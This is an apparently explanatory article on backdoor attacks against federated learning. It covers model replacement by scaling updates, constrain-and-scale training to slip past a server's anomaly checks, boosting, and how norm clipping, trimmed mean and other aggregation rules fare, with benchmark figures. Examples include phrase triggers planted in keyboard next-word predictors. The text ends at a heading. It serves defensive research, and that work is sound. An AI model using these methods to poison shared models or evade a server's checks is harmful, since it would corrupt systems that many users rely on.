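# Backdoors in federated learning

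## Federated averaging, backdoors and how an attack is measured

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate parties, without gathering the data in one place. The parties, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the result to a central server, which merges the results into a shared global model. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model. The model works normally unless an input contains a certain feature, called the trigger, in which case it gives an output the attacker chose. Federated learning is vulnerable to backdoors because the server accepts results from machines it does not control and has no access to their training data.

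### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave federated learning its name and its standard training rule, federated averaging (FedAvg). One of their motivating cases was the phone keyboard. What people type on their phones is good material for training a next-word predictor, and it includes their passwords and private messages. FedAvg leaves the text on the phone and works in rounds:

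1. The server picks m clients at random and sends each of them the current global model, Gₜ.
2. Each selected client trains that model on its own data, typically for a few passes, and arrives at a local model, Lᵢ.
3. The client sends back its update, uᵢ = Lᵢ − Gₜ, which holds one number for every weight in the model.
4. The server averages the updates and adds the average to the global model:

Gₜ₊₁ = Gₜ + η · (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₘ) / m

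The factor η is the server's learning rate. At η = 1 the new global model is the average of the local models, and a smaller η moves it only part of the way to that average. McMahan and colleagues weighted each client by its number of training examples. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, dropped the weights, as do many later papers on backdoors. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, a benchmark of federated backdoor attacks, explain that the weights would let a compromised client gain influence by falsely claiming to have a huge dataset.

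Averaging the weights of neural networks does not obviously give a working network. McMahan and colleagues tried it on two digit recognisers, each trained on its own 600 images. The average performed badly when the two had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it did better on the full training set than either original network. In every round of FedAvg, all clients start from the same global model, Gₜ. This includes any compromised client, which is part of why its model combines so easily with the others.

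### Why honest updates differ

Real clients' data are non-IID, meaning that they are not independent and identically distributed. One person texts about football and another about invoices, so each update pulls the model towards its own client's habits. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that local models overfit, drift away from the global model and perform poorly on their own, and that only averaging balances them out. These differences make attacks harder to detect. If every client held a random sample of the same pool of data, all honest updates would be noisy estimates of one quantity, and an unusual update would be suspicious. With non-IID data, an unusual update may come from an attacker or from an honest client with unusual data.

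Researchers usually simulate the effect by dividing a standard dataset unevenly. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, drew each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of shares that add up to one. In their notation, Dir(αp), p is the overall class mix and α sets how closely clients follow it. Every client has the overall mix when α is very large, and each holds a single class as α approaches zero. They split CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, among 100 clients with 500 images each. In the most skewed setting, plain FedAvg reached 30.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 86.0 per cent for ordinary training on pooled data.

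Many backdoor papers set α to 0.5, though Dao and colleagues also found 0.2 and 0.9. How much skew a given α produces depends on the notation. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026), on fine-tuning, writes the distribution as Dir(α·1), which applies α to every class separately, and treats 0.5 as severe skew. With ten equally common classes, that is the same distribution as α = 5 in the notation of Hsu and colleagues. At α = 0.5, a class makes up 10 per cent of a client's data on average in both notations, but the standard deviation is about 12 percentage points with Dir(α·1) and 24 in the notation of Hsu and colleagues.

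### A second task beside the first

The modern backdoor attack on neural networks predates its federated form. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considered a customer who pays an outside firm to train a model and accepts it if it scores well on held-out data. The paper's street-sign classifier read ordinary signs correctly but classified a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note as a speed-limit sign. Two networks could produce this behaviour together, one that reads signs and another that detects the note and then overrides the first. The attacker cannot add parts to the customer's network, but can train it to do both jobs by mixing normal examples with mislabelled ones that contain the trigger, in this case the note.

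The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in FL* (2023) compares a clean model θ with a backdoored model θ′. Both map an ordinary input x to its correct label y. When the trigger is added to x to give x′, θ still outputs y, but θ′ outputs the attacker's label y′. *Backdoor attacks and defense mechanisms in federated learning* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2025) also covers backdoors that serve as watermarks, so a backdoor need not be malicious.

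Attacks meant only to wreck the model are usually called Byzantine attacks, after a term for machines that fail in arbitrary ways, and the damage is visible in the model's accuracy. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) points out that a backdoor is harder to detect because the defender often does not know what the attacker is trying to achieve.

Unlike a backdoor attack, which changes the model's decision boundaries during training, an adversarial example leaves the model unchanged. The attacker alters an input, often imperceptibly, until the model gets it wrong. Bagdasaryan and colleagues conclude that if a backdoor requires the attacker to edit the image at test time, an adversarial example would achieve the same without poisoning. Gu and colleagues would answer that a backdoor lets the attacker choose a less noticeable mark, and that it would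 still work on models immune to adversarial examples, because neural networks are meant to treat inputs with certain properties differently. Both points hold, but the objection does not apply when the trigger doesn't require editing the input.

That depends on the kind of trigger:

- **Pixel patterns.** The attacker stamps a small patch on the digital image. For CIFAR-10, whose images measure 32 by 32 pixels, Dao and colleagues use patches of 5 by 5.
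- **Natural features of a scene.** Bagdasaryan and colleagues call these semantic backdoors. Their examples include a classifier that labels every purple car, or every car with a racing stripe, as a bird. Nobody has to touch the image, and the backdoor can fire without the attacker being anywhere near.
- **Phrases.** Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, describe a keyboard model that completes "people from New York" with "are rude". Dao and colleagues train a next-word predictor to follow "pasta from Astoria tastes" with "delicious".

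When an attacker uses a natural feature or phrase as the trigger, honest clients may hold correctly labelled examples of it, such as images of purple cars, and their updates then work against the backdoor. Sun and colleagues allow for this in their threat model, which earlier work had not done.

### Why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

If a fraction q of the test inputs contains the trigger, and the backdoored model gives the same outputs as a clean model on the rest, the backdoor can lower overall accuracy by at most q × a, where a is the clean model's accuracy on the triggered inputs. The drop is this large when the backdoored model gets every triggered input wrong, and it is never more than q.

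In practice, the drop in test accuracy is tiny. If 5 of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10 showed a purple car, q would be 0.0005 and accuracy could drop by at most 0.05 percentage points. For a model that is right 74 per cent of the time, the sampling error on 10,000 images is about 0.44 points, nearly nine times as large. If the trigger is a pixel patch that occurs in no natural photograph, q is zero and the backdoor does not change test accuracy. These figures assume that the backdoor leaves accuracy on other inputs unchanged. Learning the second task may slightly reduce accuracy on the first, but Gu and colleagues kept that reduction below 1 per cent for their Post-it trigger.

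Testing for the trigger would work if the defender knew what to look for. But a 5-by-5 patch has more than 33 million possible black-and-white patterns, and varying the colour and position adds more. Some searches are more efficient than trying every pattern, but one of them, Neural Cleanse, works only against pixel patterns in image classifiers with few classes, according to Bagdasaryan and colleagues.

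The customer in *BadNets* had held-out data, but a federated server may have none. Dao and colleagues assume a server with no clean data, reasoning that collecting any would defeat the purpose of federated learning. Rodríguez-Barroso, Luzón and Herrera (2024) argue in *RAB²-DEF* that even when a server has a test set, ranking clients by accuracy lets backdoored updates through and excludes honest clients whose data are skewed.

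### What the attacker controls and what the server sees

Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume the attacker fully controls one or more clients, such as phones infected with malware. The attacker chooses the training data, learning rate and number of training passes on those clients, can edit the weights before sending them (for instance, by scaling up the whole update) and can change tactics from round to round. The attacker does not control the honest clients or the server's aggregation rule. Data poisoning changes only the training examples, while model poisoning also interferes with the training procedure or the update.

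Assumptions about what the attacker knows differ between papers. In the benchmark of Dao and colleagues, compromised clients may share triggers and updates with one another but do not know the server's rule. Sun and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the exact size limit the server imposes on updates, which is a harsher test of a defence.

A server running plain FedAvg receives every update separately. It cannot see the training data, but it can measure each update, compare it with the rest and discard it. However, updates can reveal private data. In a keyboard model with one set of weights per vocabulary word, the non-zero entries of an update can reveal which words the user has typed. To prevent this, *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) proposes a protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates.

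In secure aggregation, each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one of them adds to its value and the other subtracts. Say two clients hold the values 3 and 5, share the mask 40 and count modulo 100. They send 43 and 65. The server learns nothing from either number alone, but their sum is 108, which is 8 modulo 100, the true total. The full protocol also works when up to a third of the clients drop out midway, because the remaining clients hold shares of the missing clients' secrets, which the server can use to remove the leftover masks.

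Bonawitz and colleagues designed secure aggregation to protect against a curious or dishonest server, and their analysis assumes that clients follow the protocol. It does not protect against a dishonest client, and it hides individual updates from the server, the only party that might have noticed an attack. Even norm clipping, which shrinks any update longer than a set bound, becomes difficult when the server cannot measure each update. Clients would have to prove cryptographically that they had stayed within the bound, and in 2019 Sun and colleagues described doing that efficiently as an open research problem.

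### Replacing the average

When the server can see individual updates, it may combine them with a rule that is less sensitive to outliers than the mean. These robust aggregation rules come from work on Byzantine failures, and four of them appear repeatedly in tests of backdoors.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two aggregation rules that treat each weight of the model separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the clients' values for each weight. The trimmed mean discards the largest and smallest values for each weight, a fixed fraction at each end, and averages the rest.

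*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) presents Krum, which compares whole updates. If the server receives m updates and up to f are assumed to be bad, it adds up the squared distances from each update to its m − f − 2 nearest neighbours and keeps only the update with the lowest total. Multi-Krum averages several of the updates with the lowest totals, so it discards fewer honest updates.

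In February 2026, *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that Multi-Krum, which practitioners had long preferred, is robust. The paper bounds the squared distance between a rule's output and the average of the honest updates, in multiples of the honest updates' variance. When one of ten updates may be bad, its formulas give a bound of about 2.6 for Multi-Krum keeping nine updates, and about 6.6 for Krum.

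Guarantees of this form are poorly suited to backdoors. They limit how far an attacker can move the model relative to the spread among honest clients, so non-IID data loosen the bound. Blanchard and colleagues assumed IID data in their original proof. The bound also does not rule out a backdoor that needs only a small change to the model.

### Measuring an attack

Main accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the global model gets right. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs for which it gives the output the attacker chose. For a next-word predictor, this is the share of triggered prompts that it completes with the attacker's chosen last word. A low ASR does not necessarily mean that the model has a backdoor. If the triggered test images come from a balanced ten-class set and include the target class, a clean model that classifies every image correctly has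 an ASR of 10 per cent.

Training normally continues after an attack ends, and honest updates may gradually remove the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues therefore proposed measuring its lifespan, the number of rounds after the end of the attack for which the ASR stays above a threshold, usually 50 per cent. With that threshold, a backdoor whose ASR holds steady at 49 per cent has a lifespan of zero. The definition is also inconsistent, because their written description uses the first round below the threshold while their formula uses the last round above it. The two give different lifespans whenever the ASR dips below the threshold and recovers.

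All these figures depend on how often the attacker gets to take part. Three patterns are common:

- In a **single-shot attack**, compromised clients act in one round only, usually with an enlarged update.
- In a **fixed-frequency attack**, one compromised client appears at regular intervals, say every tenth round.
- Under **random sampling**, the server draws clients blindly and compromised ones act whenever their turn comes.

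Random sampling is the most realistic of these and the least convenient for the attacker. If 10 of 100 clients are compromised and each round draws 10, one compromised client takes part on average, but a third of the rounds have none and about a quarter have two or more. In large deployments, a compromised client is much less likely to be selected. Sun and colleagues suggest figures of ten million phones or more, with 100 to 1,000 selected per round. With 1,000 selected, an attacker who controlled a thousand of ten million phones would have one take part in about one round in ten.

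### The BackFed benchmark

Published attacks are hard to compare because researchers tested them with different participation patterns, numbers of attackers and degrees of data skew. Dao and colleagues also found bugs, such as code that added the trigger to an image after preprocessing, when a real attacker could only have added it before. BackFed puts 14 attacks and 17 defences into one framework.

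In its main experiments, the attacker holds 10 per cent of the clients and relies on random sampling to select them. Each compromised client poisons 20 of the 64 examples in every training batch. The attack starts once the global model has converged and lasts 300 rounds. The server then trains for another 300 rounds without it, so no measured lifespan can exceed 300. On CIFAR-10 there are 100 clients, 10 per round, and the skew is α = 0.5. The starting model has been trained for 2,000 clean rounds and is 74 per cent accurate. In a round with one compromised client, roughly 3 per cent of the training examples are poisoned. The language tasks use 200 rounds of attack and 200 of observation, and their compromised clients poison all their examples.

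Some of these choices help the defender. The server sees every update unencrypted, and each compromised client holds different data, whereas several earlier papers let them share one poisoned dataset. Assuming that 10 per cent of clients are compromised strongly favours the attacker. Zhang and colleagues assume less than 1 per cent, and in a network of ten million phones, 10 per cent would be a million infected devices.

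## One client replaces the model: the attacks of 2018

In July 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that a single compromised client could put a backdoor into the global model by taking part in a single round. Earlier research on poisoning had mostly assumed an attacker who controlled a large share of the training data. A client in federated learning controls almost none of that data, but it fully controls the update it sends. By the time the paper appeared at a conference in 2020, the designers of federated learning had accepted malicious clients as a realistic threat.

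### Why a poisoned update disappears in the average

The obvious attack is to poison only the compromised client's training data, as in *BadNets*. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this the naive approach and use it as their baseline. It works against ordinary training and against older distributed schemes in which the server applies each participant's update directly to the model. It mostly fails under FedAvg, because averaging shrinks the poisoned update along with all the others, and training by honest clients in later rounds soon removes what is left. The attacker has to take part often, and even then the model learns the backdoor very slowly.

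How much the server shrinks each update depends on its settings. Many papers divide the sum of the updates by m, the number of clients in the round. Bagdasaryan and colleagues divide by n, the number of clients in the whole system, and choose a larger η to compensate:

Gₜ₊₁ = Gₜ + (η/n) · (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₘ)

The image experiments use n = 100 and η = 1, so the server adds each update to the global model at a hundredth of its size. With ten clients per round, the global model moves a tenth of the way to the average of the local models. The word-prediction experiments use n = 83,293 and η = 800, so η/n is again about a hundredth.

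### Scaling the update

Since the server will divide the update by n/η, the attacker can multiply it by n/η first. Suppose the attacker has trained a backdoored model X and wants it to become the next global model. Let L̃ be the model that the compromised client submits, and H the sum of the honest clients' updates in that round. The attacker needs

X = Gₜ + (η/n) · [(L̃ − Gₜ) + H]

and solving for L̃ gives

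L̃ = Gₜ + (n/η) · (X − Gₜ) − H

The attacker doesn't know H, which depends on data it cannot see. But once the global model has nearly converged, the honest clients no longer agree on a direction in which to improve it. Each pulls it towards the peculiarities of its own data, and these pulls largely cancel, so H is close to zero and the attacker can leave it out:

L̃ ≈ Gₜ + (n/η) · (X − Gₜ)

Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement. For example, a single parameter might be 0.50 in the global model and 0.53 in the backdoored model, with n/η equal to 100. If the compromised client submitted 0.53, the server would divide its update of 0.03 by 100, and the new global value would be about 0.5003. The client therefore submits 0.50 + 100 × 0.03 = 3.50. The server divides this update of 3.00 by 100 and adds the resulting 0.03 to the old value, which gives about 0.53.

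Ignoring H introduces little error, because the server scales H down too. Substituting the approximate L̃ into the server's formula gives a new global model of exactly X + (η/n) · H, which is the backdoored model plus the honest clients' contribution in an ordinary round. If nine honest updates to the parameter add up to 0.02, the new value is 0.5302. Early in training, the honest clients still tend to change parameters in the same direction. If each of the nine raised the parameter by 0.10, together they would add 0.009 after scaling, and the result would be 0.539, which overshoots the target by almost a third of the attacker's intended change. The attack is therefore possible in any round but more precise near convergence.

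An attacker who doesn't know n or η can find the factor by trial, raising it each time a compromised client takes part and checking whether the next global model has the backdoor. A rough estimate is enough. In the word-prediction experiments, where the exact factor was 100, smaller factors also gave a high ASR, and larger ones did not ruin the main task. If the server draws several compromised clients in one round, they can split the enlarged update among themselves.

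### Keeping the main task working

Scaling carries X into the global model, so the global model still performs the main task well if X does. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore trained X to preserve its performance on that task. In the image experiments, every batch of 64 contained 20 backdoor images and 44 ordinary ones, so that X kept training on the main task and learned to distinguish the two kinds of image. The compromised client also took more and smaller steps than the honest ones. For images, it made six passes over its data, with a learning rate that started at 0.05 and was divided by ten every two passes, while honest clients made two passes at 0.1. For word prediction, it made ten passes at a tenth of the honest clients' learning rate, while they made two.

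Small steps help because they keep X near the old global model. Near convergence, that model is close to a minimum of the main task's loss, the quantity that training reduces. For small moves from there, the added loss grows roughly with the square of the distance, so halving the distance cuts the added loss to about a quarter. The loss also rises much more slowly in some directions than in others, and a network with millions of weights has many of these flatter directions.

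Bagdasaryan and colleagues similarly argue that modern networks have the capacity to store more than their main task requires, and that the usual measures of quality show how well a model has learned that task but not what else it has learned. They offer this as an explanation, not an experimental result, though one of their findings fits it. When they put ten backdoor sentences into the word predictor at once, it completed each as intended at least 90 per cent of the time and main accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, but the update was longer.

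For word prediction, the compromised client also trained on different data. A normal client trains its model to predict each next word in a 64-word sequence. The compromised client replaced the end of each sequence with the trigger sentence and computed the loss only on the last word, so the loss did not reward changes to any other prediction. Varying the text before the trigger made the backdoor work in many contexts.

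Pixel patterns were harder because a patch can appear on a picture of anything, so the model has to learn to respond to the patch and ignore the rest of the picture. Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 20,000 ordinary images to stop X from labelling almost everything as a bird. That is 40 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training set, whereas an honest client in the experiment held about 640 images. An attacker might collect similar public photographs, but a single infected phone would not normally hold that many suitable images.

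### Training against the server's check

An update a hundred times its natural size should be easy to notice if the server can see it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues answer with a method called constrain-and-scale, which builds the server's check into the attacker's training. The compromised client minimises

L_model = α · L_class + (1 − α) · L_ano

Here L_class is the ordinary classification loss, computed on batches that mix main-task and backdoor examples. L_ano measures how abnormal the model would look to the server. It could be the distance from the global model or any other quantity that the attacker can compute and training can reduce. With α = 1 the attacker ignores the server's check. Lowering α makes the model look more normal but weakens the backdoor. The client stops training once the loss on the backdoor examples falls below a chosen limit, then scales the update and sends it.

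The method assumes the attacker knows which check the server uses. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, a convention in cryptography that a defence should remain secure even when an attacker knows how it works.

If the server checks only the length of an update, the attacker does not need the extra term. In the simpler train-and-scale method, the attacker trains X without constraint and then multiplies the update by S / ‖X − Gₜ‖, where S is the greatest length the server will accept and ‖X − Gₜ‖ is the length of the unscaled update. Train-and-scale worked better than constrain-and-scale against such checks, because unconstrained training puts more of the change into the weights that matter most to the backdoor. If the server keeps S secret, the attacker can estimate it by training a few honest models and measuring the lengths of their updates, since the server cannot accept updates from most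 honest clients if it sets S much below the top of their range.

A defender could also check angles. Comparing the directions of the clients' updates doesn't expose the attacker, because scaling changes an update's length but not its direction, and honest updates were already nearly at right angles to each other. Measuring the angle between each submitted model and the old global model works better, because the scaled model stands out. With the extra term L_ano set to one minus the cosine of this angle, constrain-and-scale reached a higher ASR than train-and-scale while looking less abnormal.

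A server with test data could instead reject any submitted model that performs badly on the main task, but it could then reject models from honest clients too. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this with an image model that was already 91 per cent accurate. Over 100 further rounds, 28 of the 100 honest clients submitted at least one model with an accuracy of 10 per cent, which is no better than guessing. Their data covered the ten classes so unevenly that a little local training could ruin the model's accuracy. The high local learning rate in this experiment also contributed, so the figure may not hold at lower rates.

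### One round on CIFAR-10 and Reddit

The image experiments used 100 clients, ten of them in each round, and a small version of ResNet-18, a standard image network. The attacker wanted the model to label certain cars as birds. Bagdasaryan and colleagues chose three features that already occur in CIFAR-10: green paint (30 images), racing stripes (21 images) and a wall with vertical stripes behind the car (12 images). They gave all these images to the attacker, so no honest client held a correctly labelled example. They report that the attack still succeeds when honest clients hold similar images, but the backdoor fades faster.

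The word-prediction experiment treated each of 83,293 Reddit users as a client, with 247 posts on average, and drew 100 of them per round. The model was an LSTM, a type of network that reads text one word at a time, and it had a vocabulary of 50,000 words. The ten backdoor sentences included "pasta from Astoria is delicious" and "search online using Bing".

In both tasks the ASR reached almost 100 per cent immediately after the single round in which the compromised client took part, and main accuracy did not fall. Data poisoning alone did not introduce the backdoor in one round. For each feature in the image task, the test set consisted of 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of three photographs that the attacker had not trained on. The image result therefore shows that the backdoor works on new views of similar cars, but it is weak evidence that it works on green cars in general.

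The backdoors faded at different speeds over the next 95 rounds. The striped-wall backdoor faded more slowly than the green-car one, perhaps because green cars look more like the honest clients' images. Even the short-lived "like driving Jeep" backdoor lasted more than 20 rounds.

The ASR of the image backdoors dropped soon after the attack and later rose again. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest that the attacker's small steps lead to a backdoored model surrounded mostly by models without the backdoor. Honest clients, which take larger steps, would first push the global model away from that point and later bring it back to a region where the backdoor works. They expect a higher learning rate for the attacker to prevent the drop, but they also report that a far lower one, 0.0001, eliminated the drop and recovery, so the explanation is at best incomplete. The word predictor showed no such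 drop. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, make up 94 per cent of its weights, and a client changes only the embeddings of words that occur in its own text, so if few people write about Astoria, few updates change the weights that hold the backdoor.

How long a backdoor lasted also depended on when it was introduced. In a run of 10,000 rounds, backdoors introduced into the word predictor at the start disappeared quickly, while those introduced after round 1,000 lasted a long time. Early honest updates are large and similar to one another, so they overwrite the backdoor. Later honest updates mostly cancel out, which also makes model replacement accurate. A deployed model that keeps training on new data is in this late phase most of the time, and a compromised client can wait to be selected.

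An attacker who controls several clients can repeat the attack whenever the server selects one of them. With 0.01 per cent of the Reddit users compromised, about eight, model replacement reached an average ASR of 50 per cent over 100 rounds. At 100 clients per round, the server would select one of the eight about once in 104 rounds, or roughly once in the whole run. To match this result, data poisoning needs 400 clients according to Bagdasaryan and colleagues' introduction, but 2.5 per cent of all clients, or about 2,080, according to their results section. Data poisoning therefore needs either 50 or about 250 times as many clients as model replacement. On CIFAR-10, model replacement with one compromised client in 100 did as well as data poisoning with 20.

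### Which phrases need the smallest update

Some backdoor sentences required an update with a much larger norm than others did. Bagdasaryan and colleagues varied the last two words of "pasta from Astoria is delicious" and measured the update norm needed for a high attack success rate, using a scaling factor of 80 throughout.

| Last word of the trigger | Word the model should predict | Length of the update |
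|---|---|---|
| tastes (11,000 uses) | delicious (11,000 uses) | 26.7 |
| is (8.6 million) | amazing (1.1 million) | 37.3 |
| looks (250,000) | delicious (11,000) | 45.7 |
| is (8.6 million) | delicious (11,000) | 53.3 |
| is (8.6 million) | palatable (1,000) | 89.5 |

The counts are from the Reddit data. A rare trigger and a common target both shorten the update. The model has learned little about what follows a rare word such as "tastes", so less has to change, and it already readily predicts a common target such as "amazing". Five sentences are too few to measure either effect precisely, and "tastes delicious" may also be easy to learn because the two words often occur together. But the longest update is more than three times the length of the shortest, though the sentences would serve an advertiser about equally well. An attacker who can choose the wording can therefore pick a sentence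 whose update is less conspicuous.

### Krum and the median

Bagdasaryan and colleagues also considered servers that replace the average with a robust aggregation rule. They found that one such rule, Krum, helps the attacker because it keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. Honest updates are nearly perpendicular to one another, so if each has length r, the squared distance between two of them is about 2r². If a compromised client submits an update of shorter length s, its squared distance from each honest update is only about r² + s², so Krum selects it. The server then adopts the backdoored model without averaging it with others, and the attacker doesn't need to scale the update. In a simulated round with 1,000 clients, a tiny fraction of compromised clients was enough to make Krum very likely to select a backdoored model.

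The coordinate-wise median, by contrast, protects against model replacement, because a value a hundred times too large affects the median no more than one slightly above it. But it also lowers accuracy on the main task. With no attack, a word predictor trained with the median reached an accuracy of 16.2 per cent, compared with 19.3 per cent for averaging, a loss of about one in six correct predictions. One likely reason is that when fewer than half of the clients in a round use a word, most of the updates to its embedding are zero, so the median is zero and the model learns nothing about the word in that round. Clipping the updates and adding noise also weakened the attack, again with some loss of accuracy on the main task.

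### Boosting only the malicious part

*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, November 2018) described a second attack. This attack also enlarged the compromised client's update, but its goal was narrower. The attacker wanted the global model to classify one particular image of a sandal as a sneaker, and there was no trigger that would work on other images. The main experiment used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes and shoes, and ten clients who all took part in every round. The clients' data were IID, which favours the defender.

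Data poisoning failed here too, as adding 1,000 mislabelled copies of the sandal to one client's data had no effect on the global model. The successful attack trained on the sandal alone and multiplied the resulting update by ten, the number of clients. By the fourth round, the global model assigned a 99 per cent probability to the wrong label, and it still learned the main task normally from the other nine clients.

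However, a server that checked individual updates could have caught this attack in every round. The submitted model was much less accurate than the global model, and the spread of its weight changes differed from an honest client's. Bhagoji and colleagues therefore added the ordinary training loss on the client's own data to the attacker's loss, along with a penalty on the distance between the client's update and the honest clients' average from the previous round. They boosted only the part of the update that concerned the sandal. If the server rejected any model more than ten percentage points less accurate than the global one, this version passed in 10 of 15 rounds.

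To pass more often, the malicious client pursued the two aims separately. It repeatedly took a step towards misclassifying the sandal, enlarged that step, and then took ten steps that restored accuracy and brought the update back towards the honest average. The accuracy of the submitted model then stayed close to that of the global model, and its distances from the other updates fell within the normal range. The attack took effect more slowly, however. In the third round the model gave the wrong label a probability of 34 per cent, compared with 93 per cent under the conspicuous attack. This rose to 89 per cent when the client assumed that the others would move the model as they had in the previous round, and started its training from the predicted result.

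The attack also got past both robust rules that Bhagoji and colleagues tried. Krum selected the compromised client's update in 26 of 40 rounds. Under the median, without boosting, the global model misclassified the sandal with about 90 per cent probability in 11 of 14 rounds. This is consistent with the finding that the median stops model replacement. The median removes the advantage of a huge update, but a client that takes part in every round and stays within the normal range can still shift the middle value a little each time, and small shifts are enough to change the label of one image.

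The two groups criticised each other's methods. Bhagoji and colleagues wrote that enlarging the whole update is ineffective before the model has converged. Bagdasaryan and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper that boosting the malicious part of the update acts like a higher learning rate on the backdoor examples. They argued that this causes catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses one task while training on another, so the attacker has to be present in every round. They added that the method changes the label of only one image and does not converge on large networks.

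Both criticisms are about real limits. A backdoor that model replacement introduces early in training doesn't last, as the Reddit runs showed, and the main Fashion-MNIST results come from a client that takes part in every round. In a large deployment, a compromised client is rarely selected, so an attack that needs only one round is the greater concern, provided that the server accepts the enlarged update.

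### How conspicuous a scaled update is

In 2018 Bagdasaryan and colleagues argued that secure aggregation would hide the enlarged update, and that anomaly detection would fail anyway because clients such as phone users vary so much. Later researchers have been more skeptical. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026), for example, describes model replacement as highly effective but less realistic in practice.

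In the BackFed benchmark, Dao and colleagues directly tested a single-shot attack with an enlarged update against plain averaging and seven other aggregation rules. The attack trained the model to respond to a fixed pixel patch. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent, averaged over 30 rounds.

| Server's rule | CIFAR-10 | Handwritten characters |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 99.4 | 87.6 |
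| FoolsGold | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Krum | 75.8 | 0.6 |
| Median | 49.8 | 0.7 |
| RFA | 23.3 | 0.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Norm clipping | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Robust learning rate | 0.0 | 0.2 |

RFA replaces the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. FoolsGold scales down updates that resemble one another. The robust learning rate reverses the server's step for each parameter where too few clients agree on the direction.

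The 2018 result holds fully against a server that simply averages, but some very simple defences stop the attack. Norm clipping cancels the scaling, and the trimmed mean discards the extreme values that scaling produces. Both brought the ASR below 1 per cent on both datasets, and neither requires knowledge of the trigger.

Krum's 75.8 per cent ASR on CIFAR-10 is consistent with the warning that this rule can pick the attacker's model, though apparently for a different reason. Dao and colleagues explain that the enlarged updates lie far from the honest ones but close to each other, which leads Krum to select them. This explanation requires at least two compromised clients in the same round. It is also hard to reconcile with the 100 per cent ASR under FoolsGold, a rule designed to suppress updates that resemble each other. Krum's failure also depends on the task, since it stopped the attack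 almost entirely on handwritten characters.

Constrain-and-scale would make the update less conspicuous, but a cap on update length would still limit the attack. If the server accepts no update longer than S, one compromised client can move the global model by at most S · η/n per round, which is S/100 when n/η = 100. If the backdoored model is further than that from the current global model, the attacker needs more compromised clients or more rounds.

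## Clipping and noise as a defence: the handwritten-digit experiments

In 2019, Sun and colleagues at Google and Cornell University tested norm clipping, which later stopped the single-shot attack in the BackFed benchmark, on a dataset of handwritten digits. Clipping updates to a length slightly above that of most honest ones stopped model replacement with almost no loss of accuracy. With a looser limit, the server also had to add random noise to stop the attack.

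### What a bound leaves to the attacker

The server sets a bound M and shortens every update that exceeds it:

clip(uᵢ) = uᵢ / max(1, ‖uᵢ‖ / M)

If M is 3, the server scales an update of length 6 down to length 3 and leaves an update of length 2 unchanged. It could instead discard any update longer than M. Sun and colleagues assume the attacker knows M and never exceeds it, and against such an attacker the two policies are equivalent.

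In model replacement, the attacker multiplies their update by a boost factor, β, to cancel the server's averaging. When all clients hold equal amounts of data and the server's learning rate is 1, β is the number of clients in the round, which was 30 in these experiments. If the boosted update can be at most M long, the update before boosting can be at most M/β long. The attacker therefore needs a backdoored model within a distance of M/β from the current global model. For M = 3, that distance is 0.1.

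The attacker searches the ball with projected gradient descent. It trains on the backdoor examples for a while without restriction, moves the model back to the nearest point in the ball, and repeats. Full replacement in one round is possible only if the ball contains a model with the backdoor.

### Sevens labelled as ones

The dataset, EMNIST, records who wrote each digit. Sun and colleagues treated each of 3,383 writers as a client with about 100 images, so the differences between clients came from real handwriting rather than an artificial split. The model was a small convolutional network, and each selected client trained it with five passes over its data.

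The attacker wanted the model to read 7s as 1s, but only 7s by certain writers. The main comparison used 30 of these writers, with about 300 images between them. Honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the same 7s.

Without a defence, the attack's success depended mostly on how many clients the attacker controlled. When 3.3 per cent of clients were compromised, an average of one took part in each round. At 0.33 per cent, one took part about every tenth round, which gave honest clients nine rounds in between to repair the model. The attack became much less effective when less than 1 per cent of clients were compromised. An attacker who appeared on a fixed schedule did slightly better than one who waited for random selection, but the pattern was the same.

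Sun and colleagues tried choosing 10, 20, 30 and 50 writers, and the attack also became harder as the number grew. A larger set of handwriting styles takes up more of the network's capacity, and honest clients hold more examples that contradict the false labels.

In the clipping tests, a compromised client took part in every round, and the server limited the length of each update to 3, 5 or 10. In most rounds, 90 per cent of honest updates were shorter than 2. The bound of 3 stopped the attack and barely affected the main task. A bound of 5 was not enough by itself, but it worked better when the server also added a little Gaussian noise to every weight. The paper's text gives the variance of this noise as 0.025, but a figure gives the same number for σ, which usually means the standard deviation, so the standard deviation was either 0.025 or about 0.16.

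These tests did not use the strongest possible attacks. Sun and colleagues point out that an attacker could search directly for the most harmful update of length M, instead of boosting one, and could plan across several rounds.

### A second test, with stronger noise

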